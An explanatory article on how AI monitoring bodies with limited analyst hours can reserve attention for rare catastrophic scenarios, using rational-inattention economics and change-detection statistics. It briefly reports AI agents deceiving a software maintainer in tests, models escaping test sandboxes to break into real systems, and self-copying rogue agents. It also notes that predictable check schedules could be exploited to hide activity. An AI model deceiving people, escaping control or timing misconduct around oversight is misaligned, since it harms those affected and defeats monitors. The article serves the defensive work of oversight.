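# Reserving Attention for Low-Probability Scenarios in AI Monitoring with Limited Capacity

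## How AI monitoring works and why unlikely scenarios lose attention

AI monitoring is the regular collection and study of information about artificial intelligence in order to anticipate harm or, failing that, notice it early. Governments, international organisations, AI companies and research groups all do it. An AI monitoring system consists of the people, software and procedures that one such organisation uses to follow AI developments. The term refers to systems that monitor AI, so a security camera that uses AI does not count. Software may do much of the reading, but analysts can also do all of it themselves.

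Most of the work is routine monitoring, the regular tracking of likely or already occurring developments such as new models, test results and common incidents. Most monitoring organisations also worry about tail scenarios, which they consider unlikely in the period at issue but which would do very great harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already hurt people daily, while forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

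Which scenarios count as unlikely depends on who is judging. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Catastrophic outcomes included those such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A team that took them at face value, however, would have to reconsider how many of its scenarios were unlikely.

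### Three monitoring bodies in late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, monitors AI mainly by testing leading systems before their release. Its researchers study, among other things, how far the systems can help with cyberattacks, how reliably they behave as intended, and whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. The 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, and set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision). The institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* describes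 one team's mission as using technical insight into where AI is heading to prepare government for the greatest challenges.

Monitors can test AI models only if they have access to them. In September 2026, President Trump asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the British testers until US labs had done their own testing. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reported that the British AI minister later said his government had worked with the White House to retain access.

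The European Commission's AI Office monitors AI as a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, evaluate those models and request access to them. It also receives unsolicited information through separate channels for citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other companies' models. Counts of its staff vary by date and by the units included. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, found 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported an official answer of over 40 in the AI safety unit and more than 140 in the whole office. Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, reported 71 in the two units that handle compliance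 and advanced-model risks, with about 40 more posts due in 2027.

Even a regulator with legal powers can get much of its information only by asking companies for it. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU had sent companies over 30 requests for information by October, on subjects from copyright to safety, and a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the law was complaining that staffing was far too low for the risks. In November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

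The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses news reports to track AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial platform processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. Language models sort these into incidents, in which AI has led to harm; hazards, in which it plausibly could; and unrelated events. About ten incidents or hazards a day remain, though the same document elsewhere gives an average of 30. By spring 2026, the OECD had collected about 14,500 of them.

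### From collection to active analysis

Suppose the volunteer who maintains a small open-source program writes on a developers' forum that an unfamiliar account submitted a harmful change to his code and then tried to persuade him to accept it. He suspects that an AI agent was responsible. This example is invented, but Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported that agents did much the same during one of the AI Security Institute's tests.

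The first step is collection, and a monitoring system collects the post only if someone has added that forum to its sources. The OECD's monitor draws on established news outlets, so it would pick up the post only after a journalist had reported on it. What it collects therefore depends on what interests the press, and that changes. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that, over time, some receive a larger share of attention and others a smaller one. A theme can become less prominent in the monitor's data even when the danger has not decreased.

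In the next step, sifting, software or a junior analyst compares each item with what the team is looking for and drops most of them. At the OECD, a smaller language model discards events that seem unrelated to any incident or hazard, and a larger one classifies the rest again. Both models start from a summary of the event, and the articles are used only in a later step. If the summary of our maintainer's post read "developer complains about spam", the item would probably be dropped, and nobody on the team would know it had existed.

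An analyst gives each surviving item a first check, which takes minutes, perhaps an hour. The analyst reads the post, looks at the account's history, searches for other maintainers with the same complaint, and considers whether a human prankster would explain it just as well. The analyst can then file the item, monitor it, or escalate it to a stage where it gets more analysts' time or more senior attention.

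At the last stage, active analysis, named analysts set aside their other work, possibly for weeks, to work out what the item means. They write to the maintainer for his records, ask AI companies whether one of their agents was running at the time, and may try to reproduce the behaviour.

The work each item requires therefore rises steeply as it moves through monitoring, from a moment of computing to several people's working weeks, and capacity starts to run out where people take over from software. A hypothetical team of ten analysts works 400 hours a week in total, 320 of them on routine monitoring. The team has a list of five tail scenarios, including an AI system copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control, and receives about 2,000 items a week. That volume is modest by real standards. The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* analysed 177,436 tools for AI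 agents that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026, or roughly 2,500 a week for just one kind of item.

If the ten analysts spent ten minutes on each of their 2,000 weekly items, they would need 333 hours, more than all their routine work takes. Software therefore has to drop most items unread. The team has 80 hours a week left after routine work, and an active analysis that occupies two analysts for a week uses all of them. The team can run one such analysis at a time, provided that nobody falls ill, no company releases a model early and no minister requests a briefing. A second worrying item in the same week must wait or take time from routine monitoring.

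### Signals, false alarms and delay

Deciding which items deserve those 80 hours would be hard even if dangerous developments were common, and their rarity makes it harder. House fires present a similar problem. For a homeowner, the house burning down this year is a tail scenario. A smell of burning on the stairs is a signal, which is an item of information that may bear on a scenario, before anyone has established whether it does. The smell usually comes from burnt toast, and calling the fire brigade in that case is a false alarm, an escalation with no real change behind it. The base rate is how often the thing people are looking for occurs among the cases they examine, here the share of burning smells that come from a house on fire. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the system's report of it, here the minutes between the first flame and the smoke detector going off.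 A more sensitive detector shortens the delay but also goes off more often for burnt toast.

The base rate of real incidents in AI monitoring can be very low. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet and broken into real organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs. A reviewer who wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms while finding those three incidents.

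A delay in monitoring can be deliberate. The OECD runs its software daily on events from one to four days earlier, so that news outlets have time to cover them. This wait brings fuller reports and does little harm to a public record of incidents, but four days might be most of the time a team has to respond to a fast-moving attack.

### Why unlikely scenarios lose out

Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, described the general problem in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). Information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so an organisation with abundant information has scarce attention and must decide how to allocate it. By Simon's test, a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Software that cuts 2,000 items to 50 passes this test, but software that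 writes a one-page summary of each item fails because it gives analysts 2,000 pages to read.

A shortage of hours would not by itself put unlikely scenarios at a disadvantage, since a team might cut everything in proportion or cut the least harmful matters first. The cuts teams make in practice depend more on the conditions under which people work.

Routine work has deadlines. The weekly report is due on Friday and the new model comes out on Tuesday, but an analyst can study the self-copying scenario next week just as well as this week. The same will be true next week, so the analyst may never study it, even though each delay is sensible by itself. Simon and James March described this tendency in *Organizations* (1958). When people have both routine and open-ended tasks, they tend to neglect the open-ended ones for the routine ones, even without much time pressure. March and Simon called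 this a Gresham's law of planning, after the rule that bad money drives out good.

Routine work also gives feedback. An analyst who misjudges how well a new model will do on a test finds out within weeks and can do better next time. If each of the invented team's five tail scenarios has an independent 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the team would see one about every twenty years. In between, almost every signal it follows up comes to nothing, and a quiet year looks the same whether the team watched well or hardly watched at all. Forecasters of AI progress have a similar difficulty. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating new ones. They also warn against basing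 plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. That habit can last a long time when there are no results to correct it.

Blame also gives even diligent, capable analysts a reason to neglect unlikely scenarios. An analyst who misses the Friday report or raises a false alarm soon faces criticism. But on the same 1 per cent assumption, an analyst who ignores all five scenarios for four years has about an 82 per cent chance that none of them happens in that time. If one happens later, the analyst may have changed jobs, and a dozen other people will have ignored it too. Saeri and colleagues cite work on risk governance which holds that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility for them is diffuse.

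Some unlikely scenarios deserve no more time than they get, and some deserve none, since time spent on them is taken from helping people whom AI is harming now. But deadlines, feedback and blame draw attention away from unlikely scenarios however large the harm would be. This neglect can end once the danger becomes obvious, as it did when the UK set aside money for its unit on rogue agents after the incidents of 2026. If the harm can't be undone, though, attention after the event is of little use.

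A team with 80 spare hours can divide them in several ways. It can rank all its work by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and work down the list without making special provision for tail scenarios. It can reserve a fixed share of analysts' time that can't be used for routine work. It can list indicators, observable events that would make a scenario more likely, and agree in advance what to do when one occurs, although Sarma and colleagues consider the means of tracking AI progress still immature. It can search widely for signals that none of its scenarios cover. Or it can accept that it will often fail to foresee rare events and spend the hours preparing to respond to them.

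## Ranking all work by expected loss, with no separate reserve

A team that ranks all its work by expected loss treats a tail scenario like any other task. It estimates how much expected harm another hour on each task would prevent, and gives the hour to the task with the highest estimate. It makes no separate adjustment, up or down, for a scenario being unlikely.

The harm that an hour's work on a risk can prevent may differ greatly from the harm the team expects the risk to cause. The forecasters' 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI this century, spread evenly over the years, comes to about 0.03 per cent a year, or 2.4 million expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. No everyday incident comes near that figure, so a team that looked only at expected loss would spend nearly all its time on extinction risk. But if nothing its analysts could find would make extinction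 less likely, they would do more good by working on fraud.

Analysts prevent harm only when their findings change what somebody does. An hour of study is therefore worth the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the harm that the better decision avoids. Economists call this the value of information. Consider again the volunteer's report of a deceptive account on a developers' forum. Suppose one such post in 500 comes from an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, that active analysis would recognise the agent half the time, and that early warning would then prevent £100 million of damage. The analysis is worth £100,000 on average, or £1,250 for each of the 80 hours it takes. The team should investigate the post if another hour of routine monitoring would prevent £400 of fraud, but file it and continue routine monitoring if that hour would prevent £2,000.

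On this view, a fixed quota for rare scenarios changes the allocation only when ranking would have given them fewer hours, and then it moves hours from work that prevents more expected harm to work that prevents less. A neglected scenario also doesn't need a quota to get its first hours. For example, the 320th hour of routine monitoring in a week probably adds less than the first hour anyone has spent working out what to do if an AI system copies itself.

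This argument is good if the team's estimates are roughly right, which is doubtful for very small probabilities, and if the team cares about the same losses as the people it is supposed to protect.

### Two regimes and a limited capacity

Economists who study rational inattention start from Simon's point that attention is scarce, and assume that people choose sensibly what to learn. After the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt applied this idea to disasters in *Inattention to Rare Events* (2011), later published in a journal as *Lack of preparation for rare events* (2018).

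In their model, tomorrow will bring either normal times or a rare event, and everyone knows the probability of each. Today each person plans one action for normal times and one for the rare event. Tomorrow there will be no time to think again, so each person will carry out the action they planned for the situation that occurs.

Each case has a best action, but the person doesn't know exactly what it is. The loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the best one, multiplied by a weight that can be higher in the rare event. Someone who has given a case no thought therefore faces an expected loss equal to that weight times the variance of their initial beliefs about the best action.

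Thinking reduces that uncertainty, but each person can process only k bits of information and must divide them between the two cases. Each bit used on a case removes three quarters of the expected loss remaining in that case, so each further bit removes less than the one before.

The best division depends on a single ratio:

R = √[(probability × cost factor × prior uncertainty in the rare event) ÷ (the same product for normal times)]

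The rare event should then get

½ (k + log₂ R) bits.

If R is at most 2^(-k), the rare event gets nothing. If R is at least 2^k, it gets everything. When R equals 1, the logarithm is zero and each case gets half. The rare event's share falls by a quarter of a bit each time either its probability or the loss from an error halves.

### A worked example

Let k be 3, so that a person who devoted all their attention to one case would cut the expected loss there to a sixty-fourth. Let the rare event have a probability of 0.001, and let prior uncertainty be the same for the rare event and normal times. The table shows how the division of attention changes as errors in the rare event cause larger losses. The unit of loss is the expected loss in normal times for a person who has given them no thought.

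| Cost of an error in the rare event (normal = 1) | R | Bits for the rare event | Share of capacity | Expected loss left in the rare event | Expected loss left in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 22% | 39.5 | 0.0395 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50% | 125 | 0.125 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 3 | 100% | 1,563 | 1 |

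If errors are equally harmful in normal times and in the rare event, the rare event gets no attention. Even after all three bits have gone to normal times, the remaining expected loss there is about 0.016, compared with only 0.001 from the rare event. Additional attention therefore does more good in normal times until an error in the rare event is about 16 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Once the ratio passes about 64,000, all the attention goes to the rare event. Ranking by expected loss is therefore not inherently biased against tail scenarios, and a team that believed in a large enough catastrophe would abandon its routine work.

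The same numbers support the complaint about quotas. Suppose a manager reserves a fifth of capacity, or 0.6 bits, for the rare event. At a cost ratio of 100 or more, the reserve has no effect because people would give the rare event more than that anyway. At equal costs, the reserve more than doubles the total expected loss, from 0.017 to 0.036.

The two right-hand columns contain the result that Maćkowiak and Wiederholt stress most. At a cost ratio of 100, the remaining loss is 39.5 in the rare event and 0.0395 in normal times. These losses are equal once each is multiplied by its probability, because otherwise the person could do better by moving some thought towards the case with the larger weighted loss. Since the rare event is about a thousand times less likely, its unweighted loss must be about a thousand times greater. Raising the cost ratio to 1,000 changes how much attention the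 rare event gets, but the ratio of remaining losses is still about a thousand to one. Losses in the rare case are inversely proportional to its probability wherever both cases get some attention. The rule fails when one case gets none. With equal costs, the ratio is only 64 to one because the rare event already gets no attention and the person can't reduce it further.

A terrible outcome therefore does not by itself prove that anybody allocated their time badly. In the published version, the two economists call people in this position "consciously unprepared". It also follows that good routine work is poor evidence of readiness for anything else, since a team could grade every new model correctly for ten years and still not know whom to call if one escaped.

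### When routine work also prepares for the rare case

So far we have assumed that knowing the best action in normal times tells a person nothing about the best action in the rare event. The two are often related, and then thinking about normal times also helps with the rare event. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt solved their model numerically for this case, with a rare event of probability 0.01 and enough capacity to cut uncertainty about normal times to a hundredth of its initial level. They found that a weak relation helps surprisingly little.

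The share of uncertainty about the rare event that can be removed by learning about normal times depends on the square of the correlation between the best actions in the two situations. With a correlation of 0.5, learning almost everything about normal times removes only about a quarter of that uncertainty, compared with about four fifths at a correlation of 0.9.

At Fukushima the correlation was evidently low, since thinking about how to run the plant well day to day had not helped the staff in an emergency. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut the power and disabled the cooling system, and the staff had to vent a reactor to prevent an explosion. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity. The staff improvised through the night, but a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building the next day. The possibility of such an earthquake and tsunami was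 already known. A safety commission had discussed a comparable one from the year 869 at a June 2009 meeting attended by officials of the plant's owner.

The two economists tell a similar story about the weekend in September 2008 before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Officials and bankers spent nearly all of it trying to arrange a sale, for which they needed to know the likely buyers and the price. Preparing for a collapse would have required them to know which other institutions would fail in turn. Officials let Lehman fail and within days were rescuing the insurer AIG.

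This case fits the low-probability explanation less well than it seems to. In an earlier draft, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt estimate from market prices that the chance of Lehman's failure had reached about one in ten when the meeting began. With the three bits of the worked example, an event with a one-in-ten chance gets about 0.7 bits even if errors in it do no more harm than ordinary ones, and errors in a banking collapse do far more. Something other than rarity must have kept people from preparing. The cases also can't test the model, because the economists chose disasters for which people had been unprepared. A proper test would include rare events that did little harm because someone had a plan.

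A monitoring team should ask which parts of a tail scenario its routine work already covers. An analyst who spends a week tracing an AI agent's account on a forum learns whom to contact at each AI company and how long the company keeps its records. That knowledge would be just as useful if a system copied itself onto other people's computers. But grading new models on standard tests doesn't teach the team which cloud provider could shut down machines in the middle of the night, or who has the authority to request it. If the team has only a few hours for the scenario, it should spend them on questions like these, which routine work won't answer.

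### When the people who prepare don't bear the whole loss

So far, the model supports ranking without a reserve. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt also imagine a social planner, an authority that wants the best result for everyone and can tell people how to divide their attention but can't give them more capacity. If people bear all the losses from their own actions and don't affect one another, the planner would choose the same division they choose themselves, so a reserve would do no good.

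The conclusion changes under limited liability, which caps a person's own losses. A company can lose no more than its capital, and an official can usually lose no more than the job. The cap weakens the incentive to think about either case, because some of the benefit of a better plan is a reduction in losses beyond the cap, which the person doesn't bear. The incentive weakens more for the rare event, where people know less about what to do, make larger errors, and so reach the cap more often. They respond by preparing for it even less.

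Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove this for a case in which the floor and the loss from a given error are the same in normal times and in the rare event, and people are at least as uncertain beforehand about the rare event as about normal times. The floor must also be low enough to take effect only for errors of at least about 1.7 standard deviations of the uncertainty that would remain in the rare event without a floor. The effect is even stronger if the floor protects people more in the rare event than in normal times.

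A cruder calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that an error in the rare event causes 1,000 times as much loss as an ordinary one, but the people who prepare for it feel only a tenth of that loss. They act as if the ratio were 100, and the share of attention they give the rare event falls from 50 to 22 per cent. If they feel only a hundredth, they act on a ratio of 10, below the threshold of 16, and give the rare event no attention.

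Society still suffers the losses beyond the floor, so the planner wants people to think more about the rare event than they choose to, even if they then think less about normal times. In AI monitoring, an analyst who overlooks a tail scenario may lose their job, but the scenario could kill a million people. A ministry or company board therefore has a reason to impose a reserve that analysts would not choose if they ranked their own work.

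The planner still ranks by expected loss, but counts everyone's losses. Limited liability is no reason to reserve time for a rare event that would deserve no attention even from people who bore all of its losses. A reserve is also a crude correction, because its proper size depends on the same probabilities and losses as the ranking it corrects.

People may also neglect a rare event because everybody else does. In the earlier draft, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that managers face milder punishment when other firms fail at the same time, and that academics prefer topics on which other academics work. When people benefit from acting as others do, which economists call strategic complementarity, they gain less from working out the right action for an event that nobody else has considered. In the worked example with a cost ratio of 100, if the best action depends half on the circumstances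 and half on what others do, attention to the rare event falls from 0.67 bits to 0.34, and the cost ratio at which people start to attend to the event at all rises from about 16 to about 61.

In this case the planner may want either more preparation for the rare event or less. When a person thinks harder about an event, others may benefit directly from the better response, but they also find it harder to predict what everyone will do, and either effect could be larger. Shared neglect of a scenario is therefore a weaker reason for a reserve than a gap between the analysts' losses and the public's.

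### Preparing a plan and watching for signals

In the model, people prepare for the rare event by deciding what they would do if it came, but they don't learn whether it is coming. A monitoring team does both kinds of work. The formula applies fairly directly to an afternoon spent drafting a procedure for a self-copying AI system, but only by analogy to one spent reading forums for signs that such a system exists.

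*Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence* (Sundaresan, 2022) uses an American presidential election to distinguish two kinds of study. An investor can study the polls to predict who will win, or take the odds as given and work out what would follow from each result. Most earlier models of rational inattention deal with the first kind, and people in those models do not neglect unlikely outcomes as they do in Sundaresan's. In the standard version, learning about an outcome takes less attention the less likely the outcome is, so people end up equally well informed whatever happens. Sundaresan instead assumes that preparing for an unlikely outcome takes as much attention as preparing for a likely one.

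Sundaresan's assumption is more convincing for written plans. A chapter on tsunamis takes as long to write as a chapter on pump maintenance, even if nobody ever opens it. In monitoring, reading the forums takes the same time every week, whether or not anything turns up, but active analysis takes no time until there is a signal to analyse. If a scenario produces few signals, true or false, analysing them will take few hours. A team can therefore reasonably agree to investigate any serious sign of a scenario for which it would never write a hundred-page plan. This is an inference from the two ways of counting effort, and neither model covers it directly.

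The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A warning is worth much less to a team that doesn't know how to respond, and a good plan for a fast-moving event may be useless if nobody notices the event starting. A team should therefore rank the two tasks as a pair. If it ranks them separately, it could give neither any time, even though an hour on each would prevent a good deal of harm.

One extension of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model is closer to monitoring because people no longer know the probability of the rare event and have to learn it from experience. They start with an estimate of 0.01, which happens to be correct. After a hundred periods without the event, they have lowered the estimate to 0.005 and give the event less attention. Then the event occurs, the estimate jumps back to 0.01, and they give the event a lot of attention after it has already happened. They reason correctly,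 but the event itself is the only evidence they ever receive. Signals could correct their estimate earlier, and the formula for preparation leaves out this benefit of watching.

In Sundaresan's model, neglecting an unlikely event also causes harm that outlasts the event. People choose today how well informed they will be after each possible outcome tomorrow. They prepare nothing for an unlikely outcome if the first step of preparation costs more than its expected benefit. If that outcome occurs, they are unsure what will happen next, so they spread their preparation over many possibilities. This leaves them poorly prepared for all of them and uncertain for some time. In a simulated financial market, traders spent more on information in total after a surprise but were still worse prepared on average. Sundaresan chose the numbers for illustration, so they can't be used to estimate how long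 a real team would take to recover.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt let people process some further information once an event has begun, the same amount whichever event occurs. This lowers the losses but doesn't change how people divide their attention beforehand, because uncertainty shrinks by the same factor in each case. In Sundaresan's version, people who start badly informed catch up to a given level, but some uncertainty remains. The easier it is to catch up, the less they gain from having prepared.

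Some experimental evidence supports the basic pattern. Sundaresan cites work from the 1970s in which Marilyn and Peter Shaw told people where in their field of vision a stimulus was likely to appear. The participants identified stimuli accurately in the likely places but not in the unlikely ones. This shows people dividing their attention by probability over a moment. It provides little evidence about whether an organisation does the same over a year, and none about whether people or organisations correctly judge the loss from an error.

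Nearly all of this literature also assumes that people know the probabilities, or at least learn them correctly. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) drops this assumption. Its decision-maker has a best estimate but doesn't fully trust it, and so chooses what to learn as if the worst probabilities within a certain distance of that estimate were true. The model isn't specifically about rare events, but the same caution is easy to apply to them. In the example with a cost ratio of 100, suppose the team thinks the true probability could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.004. Planning for 0.004 raises the rare event's share from 0.67 bits to 1.17, or 39 per cent of capacity. If the team allowed for any probability at all, it would spend its whole capacity on the rare event. A cautious team can therefore give tail scenarios a large share of its time without a quota, but it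 first has to decide how wrong its estimate could be.

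## Keeping a fixed share of capacity for unlikely scenarios

Ranking by expected loss depends on estimates, which become outdated. Suppose the ten analysts decide in January that an AI system copying itself onto other people's computers is too unlikely to deserve any of their 400 weekly hours. The decision may be correct, since even a sensible ranking can give a rare event no attention. By June, new models have become better at finding unguarded machines, and the scenario is ten times as likely. The signs are on hobbyist forums and in the logs of cloud companies, where no analyst has had a reason to look since January. The team therefore still uses the January estimate and gives the scenario no hours.

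A reserve breaks this circle by guaranteeing some hours to every scenario on the list, however low it ranks. A complete ranking would also count the value of a check that might correct a bad estimate. A reserve is a simpler substitute for calculating that value, which would require the team to estimate how wrong its estimate might be, and how fast it is going out of date, for a scenario it knows almost nothing about.

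Keeping a fixed share of capacity for unlikely scenarios helps most when their early signs appear only where analysts have no other reason to look. The argument for it doesn't apply to scenarios whose danger routine tests of new models would reveal anyway.

### Many streams and few looks

Statisticians call a version of this problem multi-stream quickest change detection with limited sampling. A stream is any source of observations over time, such as a sensor on a machine or, here, the material that bears on one scenario. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (Zhang and Mei, 2020) describes an observer who monitors K streams but can check only q of them at each step. At some unknown moment, an event changes the pattern of the data in a few streams. After each step, the observer decides whether to raise an alarm and, if not, which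 streams to check next.

The observer wants the shortest average detection delay, but must also keep false alarms rare. The usual condition is that, if nothing ever changes, the first false alarm should take at least γ looks to arrive on average. For a single stream under constant watch, Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the best possible result. When γ is large, the average delay can't be much less than

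log γ ÷ I looks,

where the logarithm is natural and I measures how much an average observation after the change differs from what the observer would have expected before it. If the change shifts the readings by one standard deviation, I is a half. With γ at 3,000, the delay is then about 16 looks. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five looks, but halving I doubles the whole delay. Vague material therefore costs the observer more than a strict standard of proof.

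An analyst reading forums doesn't have the well-defined probability distributions that these results assume. The mathematics is still useful for comparing ways to divide checks among streams, because the comparison depends mostly on how often the analyst checks each one.

### Rules for choosing where to look

Nearly every rule uses an evidence score for each stream, a running total that rises with each observation favouring a change and falls with each observation against it. The observer raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold. The simplest way to choose streams is to stay with one while its score is positive and move to the next when the score falls to zero. Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024) analyse a general form of this rule in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*.

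It works because the observer soon leaves a quiet stream. If the change being sought would shift the readings by one standard deviation, the observer spends an average of about 1.9 looks on each quiet stream, so a tour of five takes nine or ten looks. For a shift half as large, the tour takes about 16. The observer will also leave a stream that has changed on nearly half of visits to it, because the first few readings happen to point the wrong way. But the observer soon returns, and on some visit the score will climb to the threshold.

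Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that a threshold of log γ keeps false alarms as rare as required. As the permitted false alarm rate falls toward zero, the rule's delay also approaches the shortest possible with so few looks. The proof requires the observer to know in advance what the data will look like after the change, and the affected streams, if there are several, to be equally informative. When only one stream changes, a stronger earlier result shows that the observer takes at most a constant amount of time longer than somebody who can watch all the streams at once. Raising the threshold lengthens the time needed to confirm the change, while the search takes about as long as before.

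The hardest requirement for a monitoring team to meet is knowing what a change will look like. An analyst with only a vague idea of what self-copying would look like may find something mildly suspicious on every visit, so the score never reaches zero and checks on the other scenarios are delayed. The team can guard against this by limiting how long an analyst stays on any one scenario.

Some changes also can't be detected in any single stream. Complaints on a developers' forum and orders for rented computers might each look harmless, but be alarming if both rise in the same week. Chaudhuri and colleagues allow for this by letting the observer rotate among groups of streams. But five streams make ten pairs, so comparing every pair means rotating through twice as many groups as there are streams, and spending more time on each.

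An observer who can look at several streams at once can also sample those with the highest scores. This directs effort to the streams with the most evidence, but an unobserved stream keeps its old score. Suppose five scenarios have scores of 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0, and two analysts follow the top two. Nobody returns to the other three until one of the leading scores drops to 1 or below, and steady ambiguous news could keep both above 1 for months. The January estimate had the same problem, but with a probability instead of a score.

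Adding a small constant to the score of every unobserved stream at each step solves this. With a constant of 0.1, a forgotten stream at zero takes 40 steps to catch up with a leader that stays at 4. Halme and Koivunen report that small constants have done better than none in experiments, but that the best value is hard to find and the rule is hard to analyse mathematically. Zhang and Mei also find the constant hard to tune. A team that uses this rule should keep the added amount separate from the evidence. Otherwise, a scenario could reach the alarm threshold merely because nobody had observed it.

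Zhang and Mei calculate how much a neglected stream's score should rise instead of using the constant. They treat a missing observation as neutral evidence, but the probability that a change has begun grows with time, so the score still rises. The observer can also add a random element to each score before choosing which streams to check, a method called Thompson sampling. The choices are then close to random until a change occurs, after which they concentrate on the affected streams. Zhang and Mei's method did well in simulations and case studies, but it requires some prior knowledge of what the change will look like, and they did not prove a limit on its delay in detecting one.

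A fixed reserve most resembles a rule that explores at random with a fixed probability. For example, the observer might pick a stream at random on one look in ten and follow the highest score on the other nine. No stream goes unwatched forever, and the observer only has to choose the share of random looks. The drawback is that these looks continue even when the observer has found the right stream and needs only to confirm it. Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that the best known guarantee for such a rule contains a factor of 8 ÷ (1 − ε), where ε is the exploring share. For a share of one tenth, this comes to 8.9. Exploring contributes a factor of only 1.11, while the remaining factor of 8 comes from the methods of detection and proof in the earlier work that established the guarantee.

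Kartzman and colleagues remove even that penalty by letting exploration decay. With M streams, their observer explores at time t with probability

min {1, M ÷ (t − v)^(1/3)},

where v is the current best guess of when the change happened. The longer the evidence has pointed to the same starting date, the less the observer looks elsewhere. If the guess moves to a later date, exploration rises again. The time lost to exploring grows only as the two-thirds power of the total delay, so it becomes a negligible part of very long delays. The observer also needn't know how large the change will be, which makes the rule better suited to unfamiliar dangers than most of the others.

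However, the guarantee holds only for extremely strict thresholds. In simulations with ten streams and a shift of one standard deviation, the delay was 3 times the theoretical minimum at a threshold of 1,000 and still 1.7 times at 10,000. Both thresholds are far stricter than a real observer would want, since by the researchers' rule of thumb a threshold of about 8 gives some 3,000 looks between false alarms. At a threshold of 8, detecting a change takes about 16 looks at the changed stream. With ten streams, the formula prescribes purely random looking until the supposed change is 1,000 looks old, so the changed stream gets one look in ten. Detection would take roughly 160 looks in total, ten times the minimum.

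The result is similar for a team with five scenarios and 20 looks a week. Under the formula, the team would choose all of its first 125 looks after a supposed change at random, which would take more than six weeks. After 1,000 looks, almost a year after the change, it would still choose half of them at random. At this scale the team gains little from a clever schedule. It can visit its scenarios in turn, return early to any that looked suspicious, and never drop one entirely.

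### The gap between looks

How often a reserve lets the team visit each scenario follows from two numbers. Let K be the number of scenarios and r the share of all the team's looks that it reserves for them. If the analysts choose among the scenarios at random, each look in the week has a probability of r ÷ K of going to any given scenario. An event with that probability happens on average once in

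K ÷ r looks.

If five scenarios share a twentieth of all looks, the average gap between looks at the same scenario is 100 looks. If a proper look takes four hours, a team with 400 hours a week can do 100 looks, so each scenario gets about one a week. With ten times as many scenarios, the gap would grow to ten weeks. Because the reserve stays the same size, adding a scenario takes attention from the others. Shorter looks would shorten the gap, but an analyst who skims learns less from each look and needs more of them to be sure.

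Strict rotation and random selection give each scenario the same average number of looks, but different waits between them. Under strict rotation the gap is always a week, so a change that begins at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for the next look. If the analysts draw lots for each of the five weekly looks, a given scenario gets none in about a third of weeks, and the average wait doubles. The longer wait is justified only if somebody could exploit a predictable schedule, for example by hiding harmful activity on the days when the analysts check for it.

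A weekly check is useful for a danger that takes months to build up, but it will usually come too late for one that goes from first sign to disaster in two days. No plausible reserve would change that. For fast dangers, the team needs automated alerts or a response plan instead of more hours of checking.

### When the reserve crowds out routine work

The team in our example spends 320 of its 400 hours on routine monitoring. It also uses the remaining 80 hours to handle surprises in that work, such as three companies releasing models in the same week, so a reserve of 40 hours is harder to fit in than it first seems.

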